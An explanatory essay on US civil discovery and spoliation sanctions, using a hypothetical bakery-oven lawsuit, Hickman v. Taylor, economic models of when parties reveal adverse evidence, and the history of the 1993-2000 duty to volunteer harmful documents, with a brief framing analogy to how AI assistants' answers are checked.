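# Civil discovery and spoliation sanctions: making a party produce evidence against itself, and what an AI version would need

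## How a court makes a party hand over evidence against itself

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit, before trial, in which each party demands documents, written answers and testimony from the other. A court can enforce these demands. Civil lawsuits are non-criminal disputes between people, companies or public bodies over money, property or conduct. In US federal courts, Rules 26 to 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the current text. Rule 26 sets out what a party must disclose without being asked and what an opponent may request, Rule 34 covers demands for documents, and Rule 37 contains most of the penalties.

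A judge has to settle a dispute about events the judge never saw, and much of the evidence is in the parties' own files. Some of it is in adverse documents, meaning documents that damage the case of the party holding them or support the opponent's. Federal procedure relies partly on each side to reveal these documents, but much more on giving the opponent the power to demand them. AI assistants raise the same choice between trusting disclosure and compelling it, because the people who score an assistant's answers often don't see the searches and source pages behind them.

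### A lawsuit over an oven

Suppose a bakery in Ohio buys a gas oven from a manufacturer in Texas. Two years later the oven catches fire and destroys the kitchen. The bakery's owner suspects that a gas valve stuck open, but her only evidence is the burnt oven. A year before the fire, an engineer at the manufacturer emailed his manager to warn that the valve sticks when it gets hot. The owner, meanwhile, once texted an employee to skip the oven's annual service. Each side has a message that hurts its own case and that the other side doesn't know about. The judge who will get the case has seen neither message.

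The owner's lawyer opens the case with a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, it describes the plaintiff's injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for relief. The manufacturer files a written answer denying the defect, so the judge has two conflicting accounts and no evidence yet.

By then both sides should already have stopped deleting relevant material. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party expects a lawsuit, which for the manufacturer may be the day the bakery's insurer writes to complain. Its lawyers then send a legal hold, an instruction not to delete material that may be relevant to an existing or expected lawsuit. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a decision discussed in Judicature's *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a federal court held that a party that expects a lawsuit "must suspend its routine document retention/destruction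 policy". The manufacturer needs to do this because its server wipes mail after two years and the engineer's warning is already a year old. The hold has to reach the engineer and the manager, who are custodians, meaning people whose files the company will search for relevant documents. The owner also has to keep the messages on her phone.

If the email vanishes anyway, that is spoliation, which means the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. One remedy is an adverse inference, a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who lost or withheld it. The law may permit or require that conclusion. For lost electronic records, federal judges may use this remedy only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. In the meantime, no outsider watches the server and the bakery's lawyer doesn't yet know the engineer's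 name, so the manufacturer polices itself under the threat of a later penalty.

Next, Rule 26(f) requires the lawyers to confer at least 21 days before the judge's scheduling conference and to send the judge a written discovery plan within 14 days of their meeting. They must discuss preserving evidence, so the bakery's lawyer can ask how long the server keeps mail and whether anyone has switched off automatic deletion. Normally, neither side may start discovery before this meeting.

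The parties must make their initial disclosures at the meeting or within 14 days after it. This disclosure duty requires them to hand over or identify certain evidence without waiting for a request. Each side must identify the witnesses and documents that it "may use to support its claims or defenses". The manufacturer lists its safety certificates, and the bakery lists photographs and the fire department's report. Neither has to mention its adverse document, although a broader rule adopted in 1993 required many litigants to volunteer harmful material for some years. Two required disclosures go beyond the evidence a party would choose to present. The bakery must make available the records behind its damages figure, including any that bear on how large the loss really was, and the manufacturer must produce any insurance policy that might cover the judgment. After this exchange, each side knows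 roughly what case the other wants to present.

To get the rest, the bakery's lawyer must serve a request for production under Rule 34, a written demand that the manufacturer produce described categories of documents. The request must describe each category "with reasonable particularity", so he asks for all communications about the valve in this model sticking, leaking or failing, without knowing whether any exist. He may ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional, meaning that the stakes and needs of the case justify the burden of producing it. No judge has to approve the request first.

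The manufacturer has 30 days to respond. This step is the weakest in the process because the manufacturer's own employees search for the damaging email and its own lawyers decide which documents fit the request. Rule 34 prevents some of the easier evasions. A party that objects must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection, and if it objects to only part of a request, it must still allow inspection of the rest. It must produce documents either as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business or sorted to match the request, which makes it harder to hide one email among thousands of invoices. These rules don't help if the search misses the email, or if someone finds it and keeps quiet.

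Partly for that reason, the rules make lawyers personally responsible for the discovery papers they sign. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign every initial disclosure, request, response and objection, and the signature certifies the document after "a reasonable inquiry". The lawyer certifies that a disclosure is "complete and correct". For a response to a request, the lawyer certifies that it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and imposes no unreasonable burden, but not that it is complete. If a lawyer certifies wrongly without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. So a lawyer who helps to hide the engineer's email risks a personal penalty for the client's benefit. Rule 26(e) also requires a party to correct a response that turns out to be materially incomplete, but this again depends on the manufacturer admitting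 the omission.

Suppose the search turns up the email, and the engineer had copied it to the company's legal department. The manufacturer may claim privilege, a legal right to withhold certain material, chiefly confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Rule 26(b)(5) requires it to make that claim openly rather than silently leave the email out. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, which describes each withheld document well enough for the opponent to judge the claim. The bakery's lawyer sees one line with a date, a sender, the recipients and "request for legal advice regarding valve". He cannot read the email, but he knows it exists and can ask the judge to inspect it in private and decide whether it is privileged.

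If the email appears neither in the production nor on the log, testimony may still expose it. The bakery can send up to 25 interrogatories, written questions that the manufacturer must answer under oath. Its lawyer can also take depositions, recorded sessions before trial in which a witness answers questions under oath. Each side may take ten without special permission, and each lasts at most one day of seven hours. If the bakery names the company itself as the witness and lists the topics, the company must send someone to testify to everything it knows or can reasonably find out about them. A lawyer may object to a question, but the witness must still answer unless the lawyer is protecting privilege, enforcing a limit the court has set, or asking the court to halt or limit the deposition.

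The bakery's lawyer asks the engineer whether he ever warned anyone about the valve, and he says he emailed his manager. The bakery now has sworn evidence that an email is missing from the manufacturer's production. It can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, such as the valve's supplier, which may have kept a copy. The manufacturer's lawyers likewise question the bakery's staff, and one employee remembers a text about the missed service.

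Once the bakery's lawyer has the engineer's testimony, he must first ask the manufacturer for the email, because Rule 37(a) requires a good-faith attempt to resolve the matter without the court. If that fails, he files a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order production. This is the judge's first look at the evidence dispute, and he may have read little so far beyond the complaint, the answer and the discovery plan. An evasive or incomplete response counts as a failure to respond. The loser normally pays the winner's expenses on the motion, including lawyers' fees, and the manufacturer owes them even if it hands over the email the day after the bakery files. A party does not have to pay if its position was substantially justified.

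The heavier penalties, in Rule 37(b), apply when a party disobeys an order. If the manufacturer disobeys, the judge may treat the disputed fact as established, bar the manufacturer from contesting it, strike its pleadings, hold it in contempt, or enter judgment against it. If a plaintiff disobeys, the judge can dismiss the case. Treating the fact as established fits this problem especially well, because it gives the bakery roughly what the email would have and so removes the benefit of hiding the email. But the bakery reaches this stage only because the engineer answered truthfully. If he had forgotten the email or lied, the judge would have had little reason to order another search.

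Once the parties have exchanged the email and the text message, their lawyers can estimate what the case is worth, and they may well settle. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025), only 1,681 of the 407,379 civil cases that federal district courts closed in the year to September 30, 2025 reached trial, or 0.4%. In the year to June 30, 1990, there were 9,263 trials, 4.3% of the total. (The table records the stage at which a case ended and not the reason, so it does not count settlements, and 60,674 of the 2025 cases closed without any court action.) An adverse document therefore mostly affects negotiations between parties who have both read it. If the oven case does go to trial, the bakery must show that its account is more likely than not. The jury will decide on the evidence the parties present, and the judge will not search the manufacturer's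 server.

### Where the rules came from

American trials once left much more room for surprise. In a 1906 address to the American Bar Association, *The Causes of Popular Dissatisfaction with the Administration of Justice*, Roscoe Pound attacked what he called the sporting theory of justice. He argued that lawyers treated procedure the way a professional football coach treats the rules of the sport, and that the judge had become a "mere umpire" who decided the contest as counsel presented it and did not search independently for the truth. Most of his examples were of abuses other than concealment, such as new trials over technical errors, bullied witnesses, and experts turned into partisans. But his complaint applies to concealment too, because when a lawsuit is treated as a game, a party gains an advantage by holding a document the other side has never seen.

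The Supreme Court adopted the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure on December 20, 1937, and they took effect on September 16, 1938 (U.S. Courts, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). Before then, the parties had learned about each other's facts mainly from the pleadings, the formal statements of claim and defense. The new rules limited the pleadings to giving notice of the dispute and had the parties learn the facts through discovery instead. They met Pound's criticism only in part, because the judge remained something of an umpire and the new powers went to the parties. Those powers were weaker than they are now. Rule 34 at first required a party who wanted documents to file a motion, show good cause and obtain a court order. Today the party serves the request directly, and the judge gets involved if the parties disagree about it.

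The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) contains a much-quoted defense of the system. On February 7, 1943, the tug *J. M. Taylor* sank while helping tow a railroad car float across the Delaware River at Philadelphia, and five of its nine crew drowned. The owners hired a lawyer named Fortenbaugh, who privately interviewed the four survivors and had them sign statements. Four of the five families settled. The fifth claimant, Hickman, sued and sent 39 interrogatories. In the 38th, he demanded exact copies of any written statements from crew members and a detailed account of any oral ones. The owners and Fortenbaugh refused. The trial court held them in contempt and ordered them imprisoned until they complied, but the court of appeals reversed.

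Writing for the Supreme Court, Justice Murphy endorsed broad discovery, saying that civil trials need no longer "be carried on in the dark". He wrote that "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts" was essential to proper litigation, and that either side could make the other "disgorge whatever facts he has in his possession". A party could no longer defeat a request by calling it a "fishing expedition", the old objection that an opponent was just searching for evidence.

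The Court then ruled against Hickman. The survivors' statements were not privileged, because they were not confidential communications between lawyer and client, but they were part of what the court of appeals had called the "work product of the lawyer". The Court reasoned that if opponents could get such papers on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". A power to demand records changes what people choose to record, and the Court thought the damage to legal work would outweigh what Hickman stood to gain.

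The Court thought he had little to gain because he could get the same facts in other ways. The survivors had testified at a public hearing, he could interview them himself, and the owners had already answered his broad questions about the accident under oath. Full and honest answers would have included whatever Fortenbaugh had learned, and the Court would not assume the answers were incomplete or dishonest when Hickman had not suggested it. The Court thus endorsed compelling an opponent to give up facts but also trusted the tug owners to be candid, in a case where the four survivors could have contradicted a lie. It left an exception for witnesses who had become unavailable or hard to reach. Rule 26(b)(3) now contains a general version of that exception. A party can obtain material the other side prepared for litigation by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot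 get the equivalent without undue hardship, though the judge must still protect the opposing lawyer's opinions and theories.

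## A model of when a party reveals harmful evidence

In *Hickman*, the Supreme Court trusted the tug owners to be candid. Economists have asked when a party would reveal damaging evidence without an order or the threat of a penalty, because silence would hurt it more. Under strict assumptions, it always would, and discovery would be unnecessary. But a party can benefit from hiding evidence if others are at all unsure whether it has any, and a simple model shows how much a search and a penalty can change that.

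### Why silence can give a party away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six. Economists call this result unraveling. The seller of a full box discloses his count so that buyers don't value his box as an average one. This lowers the average among the undisclosed boxes, so the seller with 99 apples discloses too, and so on down. Grossman assumed a monopolist who would never meet his customers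 again, because such a seller should find it easiest to withhold information, and found that even he could not gain by staying silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can report them as vaguely as he likes, but never falsely. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will only choose a report that leads the buyer to value the product at least as highly as the full data would. A buyer who interprets reports correctly also values products correctly on average. Since no product is valued below what its data justify, none can be valued above it either. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman gains nothing by being vague.

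In the oven case, if everyone knew the manufacturer had a report on the valve, the judge could assume the worst until the manufacturer produced it. An adverse inference rests on similar reasoning, but the law allows one only under certain conditions.

The result holds only if the judge can verify the evidence, knows which facts matter and which decision the party wants, and is skeptical enough to hold the party's silence against it. Revealing the evidence must also cost nothing and, most importantly, everyone must know that the party has it. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which the bakery's lawyer cannot do.

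In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports that many, choosing the most favorable. A judge with a week for a trial has a similar limit.

### When the party may have nothing to reveal

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

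To apply the same idea to the oven case, suppose the manufacturer may have hired a laboratory to test the valve before the fire. Let v be the share of the disputed money that the manufacturer keeps if the judge sees the test report. A report that proves the valve caused the fire has v = 0, a report that clears it has v = 1, and every value in between is equally likely. The manufacturer has a report with probability p. The judge knows p but not whether a report exists, and a manufacturer without one cannot prove this. If the manufacturer produces no report, the judge lets it keep a share s, the average value of v among manufacturers that would stay silent.

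A manufacturer with a report reveals it if v is higher than s and hides it if v is lower. Call the cutoff t, so that t = s. The silent companies then consist of two groups:

- Companies with no report make up a share 1−p of all companies. The test they never ran could have come out anywhere, so their average is 1/2.
- Companies hiding a report make up a share p × t. Their reports lie between 0 and t, so their average is t/2.

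The value of silence is the weighted average of the two:

s = [(1−p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1−p) + p·t]

Setting s equal to t and multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1−p)·t − (1−p) = 0. The positive solution of this quadratic is

t = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p))

When the judge thinks a report is as likely as not to exist, p is 0.5 and t is about 0.41. So 41% of the companies that have a report hide it, and they hide the most damaging ones. A company whose report is worth 0.05 gets 0.41 by keeping quiet. The cutoff falls to 0.24 when p is 0.9 and to 0.09 when p is 0.99. Unraveling is complete only when the judge is certain that a report exists.

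The inference also hurts companies that have no evidence to hide. A manufacturer that never tested the valve deserves 0.5 on average, but it gets 0.41 when p is 0.5 and only 0.09 when p is 0.99. A judge who relies on suspicion alone can therefore get more evidence only by being harsher on companies that are silent because they have none.

Shavell (1989), in *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation*, found a similar cutoff in a model of lawsuits where only the plaintiff has private information. Plaintiffs who expect a judgment above a certain level reveal their evidence, if they can credibly establish it, and settle for more than they would have by staying silent. Plaintiffs with weaker cases stay silent and settle too. Part of the reason, which differs from Dye's, is that the defendant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That offer may be high enough to satisfy even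 the strongest silent plaintiff, who then has no reason to reveal evidence.

### Adding a search and a penalty

Now give the bakery a right to search. If the manufacturer hides a report, discovery finds it with probability q. The judge then decides the case on the report and also imposes a penalty F, measured so that F = 1 equals the whole amount in dispute. A company that hides its report gets s if the search fails and v − F if it succeeds. It therefore reveals when

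v ≥ (1−q)·s + q·(v − F)

Subtracting q·v from both sides and dividing by 1−q gives v ≥ s − qF/(1−q). The threat of discovery therefore lowers the cutoff by qF/(1−q).

The value of silence changes too, because the search removes some of the hiders from the silent group. In the formula for s, p·t becomes p·(1−q)·t, and p·t² becomes p·(1−q)·t². Suppose p = 0.5, the search succeeds one time in five (q = 0.2), and the penalty equals the amount in dispute. The threat is then worth 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so t = s − 0.25. Substituting this into the new formula gives 0.2t² + 0.6t − 0.125 = 0, so t is about 0.20. A fairly poor search with a stiff penalty therefore cuts the share of holders who hide their reports from 41% to 20%. The search then finds a fifth of the hidden reports, leaving about 16% of all existing reports hidden.

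| Chance the party has evidence (p) | Chance a search finds it (q) | Penalty (F) | Party hides evidence worth less than (t) | Value of silence (s) | Share of existing evidence that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.41 | 0.41 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0 | none | 0.24 | 0.24 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0 | none | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 16% |
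| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 35% |

In the row with a search but no penalty, the cutoff rises slightly, from 0.41 to 0.43, so companies surprisingly hide more than they did with no search at all. A company caught hiding a report is no worse off than if it had disclosed it, and a company that stays silent looks more innocent after a search that finds nothing. The search still uncovers some of the hidden reports.

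If the penalty is large enough, every company that has a report reveals it. Only companies with no report then stay silent, so s is 0.5, and the condition for full disclosure is F ≥ (1−q)/(2q). If a search works half the time, the penalty must be at least half the amount in dispute. If it works one time in five, the penalty must be at least twice that amount, and if it works one time in twenty, at least 9.5 times. These figures don't depend on p. Honest companies also do better than they did under suspicion alone, because the penalty deters hiding and so makes silence more believable.

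### When two opposing parties are enough

An old defense of adversarial procedure is that each party to a lawsuit will reveal what the other hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) tested this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, because the judge's skepticism can lead even a single party to reveal the facts. If the judge is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less prior knowledge and less skill at inferring what a party's silence means.

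Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition for full revelation in Milgrom and Roberts's model as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. The bakery and the manufacturer seem to meet that condition, since any fact about the valve that hurts one of them helps the other. But the party who wants the fact known must also be able to prove it. The bakery would gladly show the judge the engineer's email, but the manufacturer has it and doesn't want to disclose it. Discovery moves the document to the party with a reason to use it. That is probably the best theoretical argument for a power to demand evidence, and it applies even if the judge is bad at interpreting silence.

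Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when hiding information is costly, under some conditions competing parties each reveal more as the other does. When disclosing information is costly instead, each party reveals less as the other reveals more, and adding another party can leave the decision-maker worse informed. By this reasoning, a court should make it costly to conceal evidence and keep the cost of producing it low.

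### What discovery does to settlements

Most lawsuits end in bargaining, so economists have studied how discovery changes the bargain. *An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (Sobel, 1989) models a dispute in which only the plaintiff knows whether the injury is serious or mild, and only the defendant knows whether its case is strong or weak. The defendant makes an offer. If the plaintiff rejects it, a mandatory discovery rule forces the defendant to reveal its information truthfully, at some cost. The plaintiff then makes a final demand, and if the defendant refuses, they go to trial.

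Sobel found that no defendant discloses voluntarily if disclosure costs anything. A defendant with a weak case obviously won't. A defendant with a strong case could use its evidence to lower the plaintiff's demand, but the plaintiff moves last and will still ask for as much as a trial would cost the defendant, so the defendant would pay to produce evidence and gain nothing. This holds even if the plaintiff treats silence as proof of weakness, because a defendant with a strong case can refuse the demand and go to trial. Sobel conceded that the result is this extreme only because the plaintiff moves last, but he thought disclosure would often cost a party more than it gained in other set-ups too.

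Mandatory disclosure also reduces trials in this model. Suppose half of all plaintiffs have serious injuries, a strong piece of evidence shifts the judgment by $100,000, and a trial costs the two sides a combined $100,000. Sobel's formula then puts the chance of a trial at 25% or less with mandatory disclosure and 25% or more without it. Plaintiffs gain from the rule and defendants lose. A 1994 model by the legal scholar Bruce Hay also implies that discovery hurts the party with private information, but the opposite can be true if the parties may make settlement offers throughout discovery.

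Cooter and Rubinfeld (1994), in *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery*, reached a different conclusion about trials. In their model, the parties settle unless the plaintiff's expected judgment exceeds the defendant's by more than they would save by settling. Each side therefore volunteers facts that correct its opponent's false optimism and hides facts that correct false pessimism. Suppose the oven case is worth $200,000. The manufacturer knows this, but the bakery has never heard of the email and expects $80,000. If the two sides have equal costs and bargaining power, they settle halfway, at $140,000. If discovery exposes the email, they settle at $200,000, so hiding it would save the manufacturer $60,000.

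Compelled disclosure thus makes the bakery more optimistic, and Cooter and Rubinfeld expect this effect to produce more trials across many cases. Disclosure can stop the plaintiff in Sobel's model from gambling on a high demand in the hope that the defendant is weak, but it can also stop a party like the bakery from settling for too little. The settlement rate is therefore a poor measure of whether discovery works. Sobel pointed out that a court could raise the rate just by making trials more expensive. Cooter and Rubinfeld's better argument for compulsion is that it moves settlements closer to what the case is worth.

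Both models probably understate the need for discovery. Sobel assumes that the judge and jury learn the parties' private information at trial, and Cooter and Rubinfeld assume that trial judgments are right on average. Without discovery, the email in the oven case might never come out. The manufacturer would then expect a trial to cost it $80,000 as well, and the case would settle for that amount.

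Cooter and Rubinfeld also considered whether inferences from silence could replace compulsory discovery. They doubted it, because a party may not know what kinds of information its opponent has, and so cannot tell which silences matter. It may also avoid mentioning a worry for fear of alerting the opponent to an advantage. They added that compulsory discovery would be rarer if the inference worked well. This last point is weak, since a legal rule can survive for many reasons, but the first closely matches the bakery's problem.

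### The power to impose costs

The main economic objection to discovery is that the party demanding documents doesn't pay most of the cost of finding them. Suppose the bakery's lawyer can write a request for $500, the manufacturer must spend $20,000 to answer it, and the answer will probably add $3,000 to the claim's value. The lawyer will send the request because $3,000 is more than $500, even though the two sides together spend $20,500. Cooter and Rubinfeld call this misuse, and they call it abuse when the requester knows that the total cost exceeds the benefit.

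A plaintiff can profit from a discovery request even if it turns up nothing. In Cooter and Rubinfeld's model with equal bargaining power, every extra dollar of discovery cost that a plaintiff can credibly threaten to impose raises the early settlement by 50 cents. A threatened $20,000 search is therefore worth about $10,000 to the plaintiff before it begins. Lawyers with a reputation for carrying out such threats can make them more credibly. Similarly, in Sobel's model, if disclosure is mandatory and expensive enough, even an uninjured plaintiff can extract a settlement, provided that some plaintiffs are truly injured.

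Cooter and Rubinfeld proposed that the party answering requests should pay its own costs up to a fixed limit, and the requester should pay any reasonable costs beyond that. Suppose answering requests costs the defendant $2,000 and the plaintiff $1,000. With a limit of $1,500, the plaintiff would pay its own $1,000 plus the defendant's extra $500, so each side would pay $1,500. The court would set the limit from similar past cases, so neither side could change it by spending more. This would stop the bakery from sending the $20,000 request once the manufacturer had reached its limit. Judges would only have to decide whether the stated costs were reasonable, instead of guessing what unseen evidence might be worth.

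The proposal has a drawback when a party is hiding something. The bakery would have to pay for a search before knowing whether the email exists, and the manufacturer would have a reason to exaggerate the cost. Cooter and Rubinfeld thought that limiting the charge to reasonable costs would curb the exaggeration, and that lawyers who work for a share of the winnings could finance poorer plaintiffs. Those lawyers would still have to risk money on evidence they had not seen.

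### Deletion, searching and unwritten documents

In the model with a search and a penalty, a party can only reveal its evidence or keep quiet about it, but a real party can also delete it. If the manufacturer's deletions reduce the chance of discovery from one in five to one in twenty, and the penalty stays at the amount in dispute, the cutoff rises from 0.20 to 0.37, close to the 0.41 it would be without discovery. Raising the penalty for hiding evidence helps less after a deletion, because the court must first learn that the evidence existed. A separate penalty for deletion has the same problem. Backup copies and other people's inboxes get much of their value from showing the court what was deleted.

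The model also treats the chance of discovery as fixed, but in practice it depends on how well the bakery's lawyer guesses what to ask for and how hard the manufacturer chooses to look. Sobel listed this among the limits of his analysis, in which discovery costs the plaintiff nothing and always reveals everything. He wrote that a more realistic model would have the plaintiff "grope about" for the issues on which the defendant has useful information.

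Finally, the chance that evidence exists may depend on the rules. The Court in *Hickman* worried that lawyers would stop writing things down if opponents could demand their papers, and a manufacturer can likewise stop testing valves. Without discovery, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the cutoff from 0.24 to 0.41, so hiding an existing report becomes safer as fewer companies test. A manufacturer that chose not to test has no report to find, and it counts as innocent in the model.

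## The American duty to volunteer harmful documents

A court can order each party to volunteer harmful evidence without waiting for an opponent to ask for it. Many US federal courts did so between 1993 and 2000, and judges in two districts tried again from 2017 to 2020. The duty caused fewer disputes than its critics had predicted, and the second attempt may have shortened cases. But nobody has measured how many harmful documents either version brought out, or how many stayed hidden.

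### What the 1993 rule required

The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, made up of judges, practicing lawyers and law professors, drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. In 1991 it proposed that each party disclose important information at the start of a case without waiting for a request. The committee (2023) later recalled that this draft met considerable resistance. The final rule tied the duty to disputed facts "alleged with particularity", meaning facts that the complaint or the answer set out in specific terms.

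Stienstra (1994), in *Implementation of Disclosure in Federal District Courts*, summarized what each party had to provide within ten days of the lawyers' planning meeting:

- the name and contact details of everyone likely to have discoverable information relevant to those disputed facts, and the subjects of that information
- a copy of all relevant documents and objects that the party held or controlled, or a description of them by category and location
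- a calculation of any damages it claimed, with the supporting documents
- any insurance policy that might cover the judgment

The last two items remain in today's rule. The first two went much further than today's rule, because they required a party to disclose anything relevant to a disputed fact, whichever side it helped.

In the oven case, the manufacturer's duty would have depended heavily on the wording of the bakery's complaint. If the complaint had said only that the oven was defective, the manufacturer would not have had to search its design files. The drafters' official note gave nearly the same example, a claim that a product with many parts is defective in some unspecified way. If the complaint had said that the gas valve stuck open when hot, and the manufacturer had denied it, the duty would have covered both the engineer's name and his email. The rule therefore most helped plaintiffs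 who already had a good idea of what had gone wrong.

Even then, the manufacturer didn't have to hand over the email. It could describe a category, such as "engineering correspondence about gas valves, Houston office", and wait for the other side to request the documents. The description would still have been a great help to the bakery's lawyer, who in the original story didn't know the engineer's name or where to look.

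The rule's automatic penalty was also badly suited to harmful documents. Rule 37(c)(1) bars a party from using evidence that it should have disclosed and didn't. This is a serious threat to a manufacturer that forgets to list its safety certificates, but not to one that hides the engineer's email, which it never wanted the jury to see. The drafters knew this, and they let judges impose other sanctions, such as telling the jury about the failure. But a judge could do that only after someone had discovered the email, and in the model from the previous section, the same penalty deters far less concealment when searches rarely succeed. A duty to volunteer gives the judge grounds to punish concealment but does much less to raise the chance of detecting it.

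### Scalia's dissent and the replies

The Supreme Court approved the rule in 1993 over a dissent by Justice Scalia, which Justices Thomas and Souter joined on this point. Scalia objected mainly that the duty did not fit American litigation, because lawyers owe their own clients zealous advocacy and the rule made them help the opponent without being asked. A lawyer also had to decide which documents were relevant to the other side's allegations. That selection reveals something of how the lawyer sees the case, and the Court had protected lawyers' thinking from this kind of exposure in *Hickman*. Scalia also expected new disputes about what counted as relevant. He thought the change premature because many districts had just begun their own experiments with disclosure under the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, which required every district to adopt a plan to reduce cost and delay.

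William Schwarzer, a federal judge who then directed the Federal Judicial Center (FJC), the research agency of the federal courts, was a prominent defender of disclosure. He replied that lawyers already had to hand over harmful documents when an opponent asked for them, so the rule changed when they did so more than whether they did. Other supporters saw the conflict as much older than the rule. Wayne Brazil had written in 1978 of a "fundamental antagonism" between seeking truth through disclosure and the protective, competitive impulses of the adversary system. On that view, ordinary discovery already asks lawyers to act against their clients' immediate interests, and a disclosure duty just makes this harder to ignore.

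Schwarzer's reply works well against the complaint about loyalty, since nobody thinks the manufacturer's lawyer betrays the client by answering a valid request for emails about the valve. It works less well against the complaint about judgment. When the bakery's lawyer writes a request, he decides what he wants, and the manufacturer's lawyer can follow the wording. Under the 1993 rule, the manufacturer's lawyer had to work out what the bakery would want. If he did it halfheartedly, the bakery would probably never know.

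Neither side had much evidence. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the legal scholar Brooke Coleman faulted the rulemakers because they "neither sought out nor utilized" what state courts that imposed similar duties had learned. Opponents tried and failed to get Congress to strip the disclosure provisions from the rule, which took effect on December 1, 1993.

### How many districts opted out

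The drafters allowed each of the 94 federal districts to exempt some or all of its cases from the initial disclosures, and allowed the parties to a case to agree to skip them. Stienstra, an FJC researcher, counted 52 districts that had exempted cases by February 1994, although 25 of those decisions were provisional. Stienstra (1995) repeated the count a year later in *Implementation of Disclosure in United States District Courts* and found that 45 districts applied the rule and 49 did not.

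Fewer districts rejected the duty than this suggests. Of the 49 districts, just over half the country, only 28 routinely exempted every case from any such requirement. Five others required similar disclosures under their own rules or plans, fifteen let individual judges order them, and one applied the federal rule to a few types of case.

The count also overstates how many districts made parties volunteer harmful documents. Six of the 45 districts that had adopted the rule changed it significantly, usually by dropping either the damages calculation or the duty to disclose adverse material. The Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, was one of those that dropped the duty to disclose adverse material. By 1998, according to an update with the same title (Stienstra, 1998), the federal courts in Los Angeles and Nevada also applied the rule but required parties to disclose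 only documents that tended to support their own side. A manufacturer sued in one of those districts could keep the engineer's email to itself, even though the district counted as an adopter.

The patchwork was a poor natural experiment because districts had chosen their own rules, often in line with what their judges and lawyers already did. A difference between adopting districts and those that opted out could easily have had other causes.

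### The evidence before the 2000 amendment

By 1996 the drafting committee was reconsidering discovery as a whole and asked for data. In 1997 the FJC surveyed the lawyers in 1,000 recently closed cases, chosen at random nationwide. The Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (1999), the senior body that reviews the drafters' proposals, summarized the results. About two-thirds of the cases had involved some kind of disclosure, often in districts that had supposedly opted out. The effects were smaller than either supporters or opponents had predicted. Most lawyers who noticed an effect said that disclosure reduced expense, the amount of discovery, the number of disputes and the time to resolution. The many side disputes that people had feared over the duty itself had not occurred.

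These results are encouraging, but they count only lawyers who thought disclosure had made a difference. "Some kind of disclosure" also included cases where a party volunteered only its own best evidence, so the survey cannot separate the effect of volunteering harmful documents from that of exchanging witness lists early.

The RAND Institute for Civil Justice gave the committee a second report, based on cases it had collected to evaluate the Civil Justice Reform Act. The 1998 analysis compared cases from districts with different policies and found no significant effect of early disclosure on how long cases took or how many hours lawyers spent on them. The two studies are compatible if disclosure helped a little in some cases and did nothing in most. Neither examined whether parties had disclosed what they were supposed to.

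### The 2000 amendment

In 1999 the rulemakers proposed to end the opt-outs and narrow the duty to its present scope, which covers only the witnesses and documents that a party "may use to support" its own case. The Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure said this removed the requirement that lawyers disclose "information harmful to their clients without a formal discovery request". The committee approved the change by 11 votes to 1, and it took effect in 2000.

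The main argument for the new package was national uniformity. Districts that applied the 1993 rule wanted to extend it to everyone, while districts that had opted out wanted to keep their own practices. Lawyers' organizations strongly favored a single rule. The American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, which had opposed the 1993 version, supported the package because it was uniform and no longer required parties to volunteer harmful information. Dropping this controversial part of the duty helped the committee win support for applying the rest everywhere. The committee did not argue that requiring parties to volunteer harmful documents had failed, and its summary of the FJC survey was mostly favorable to disclosure.

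The amendment exempted eight categories of proceedings from even this narrower duty. The committee estimated that these made up more than a third of civil filings. In the remaining cases, the parties could agree to forgo disclosure, and if they disagreed, either could ask the judge to decide.

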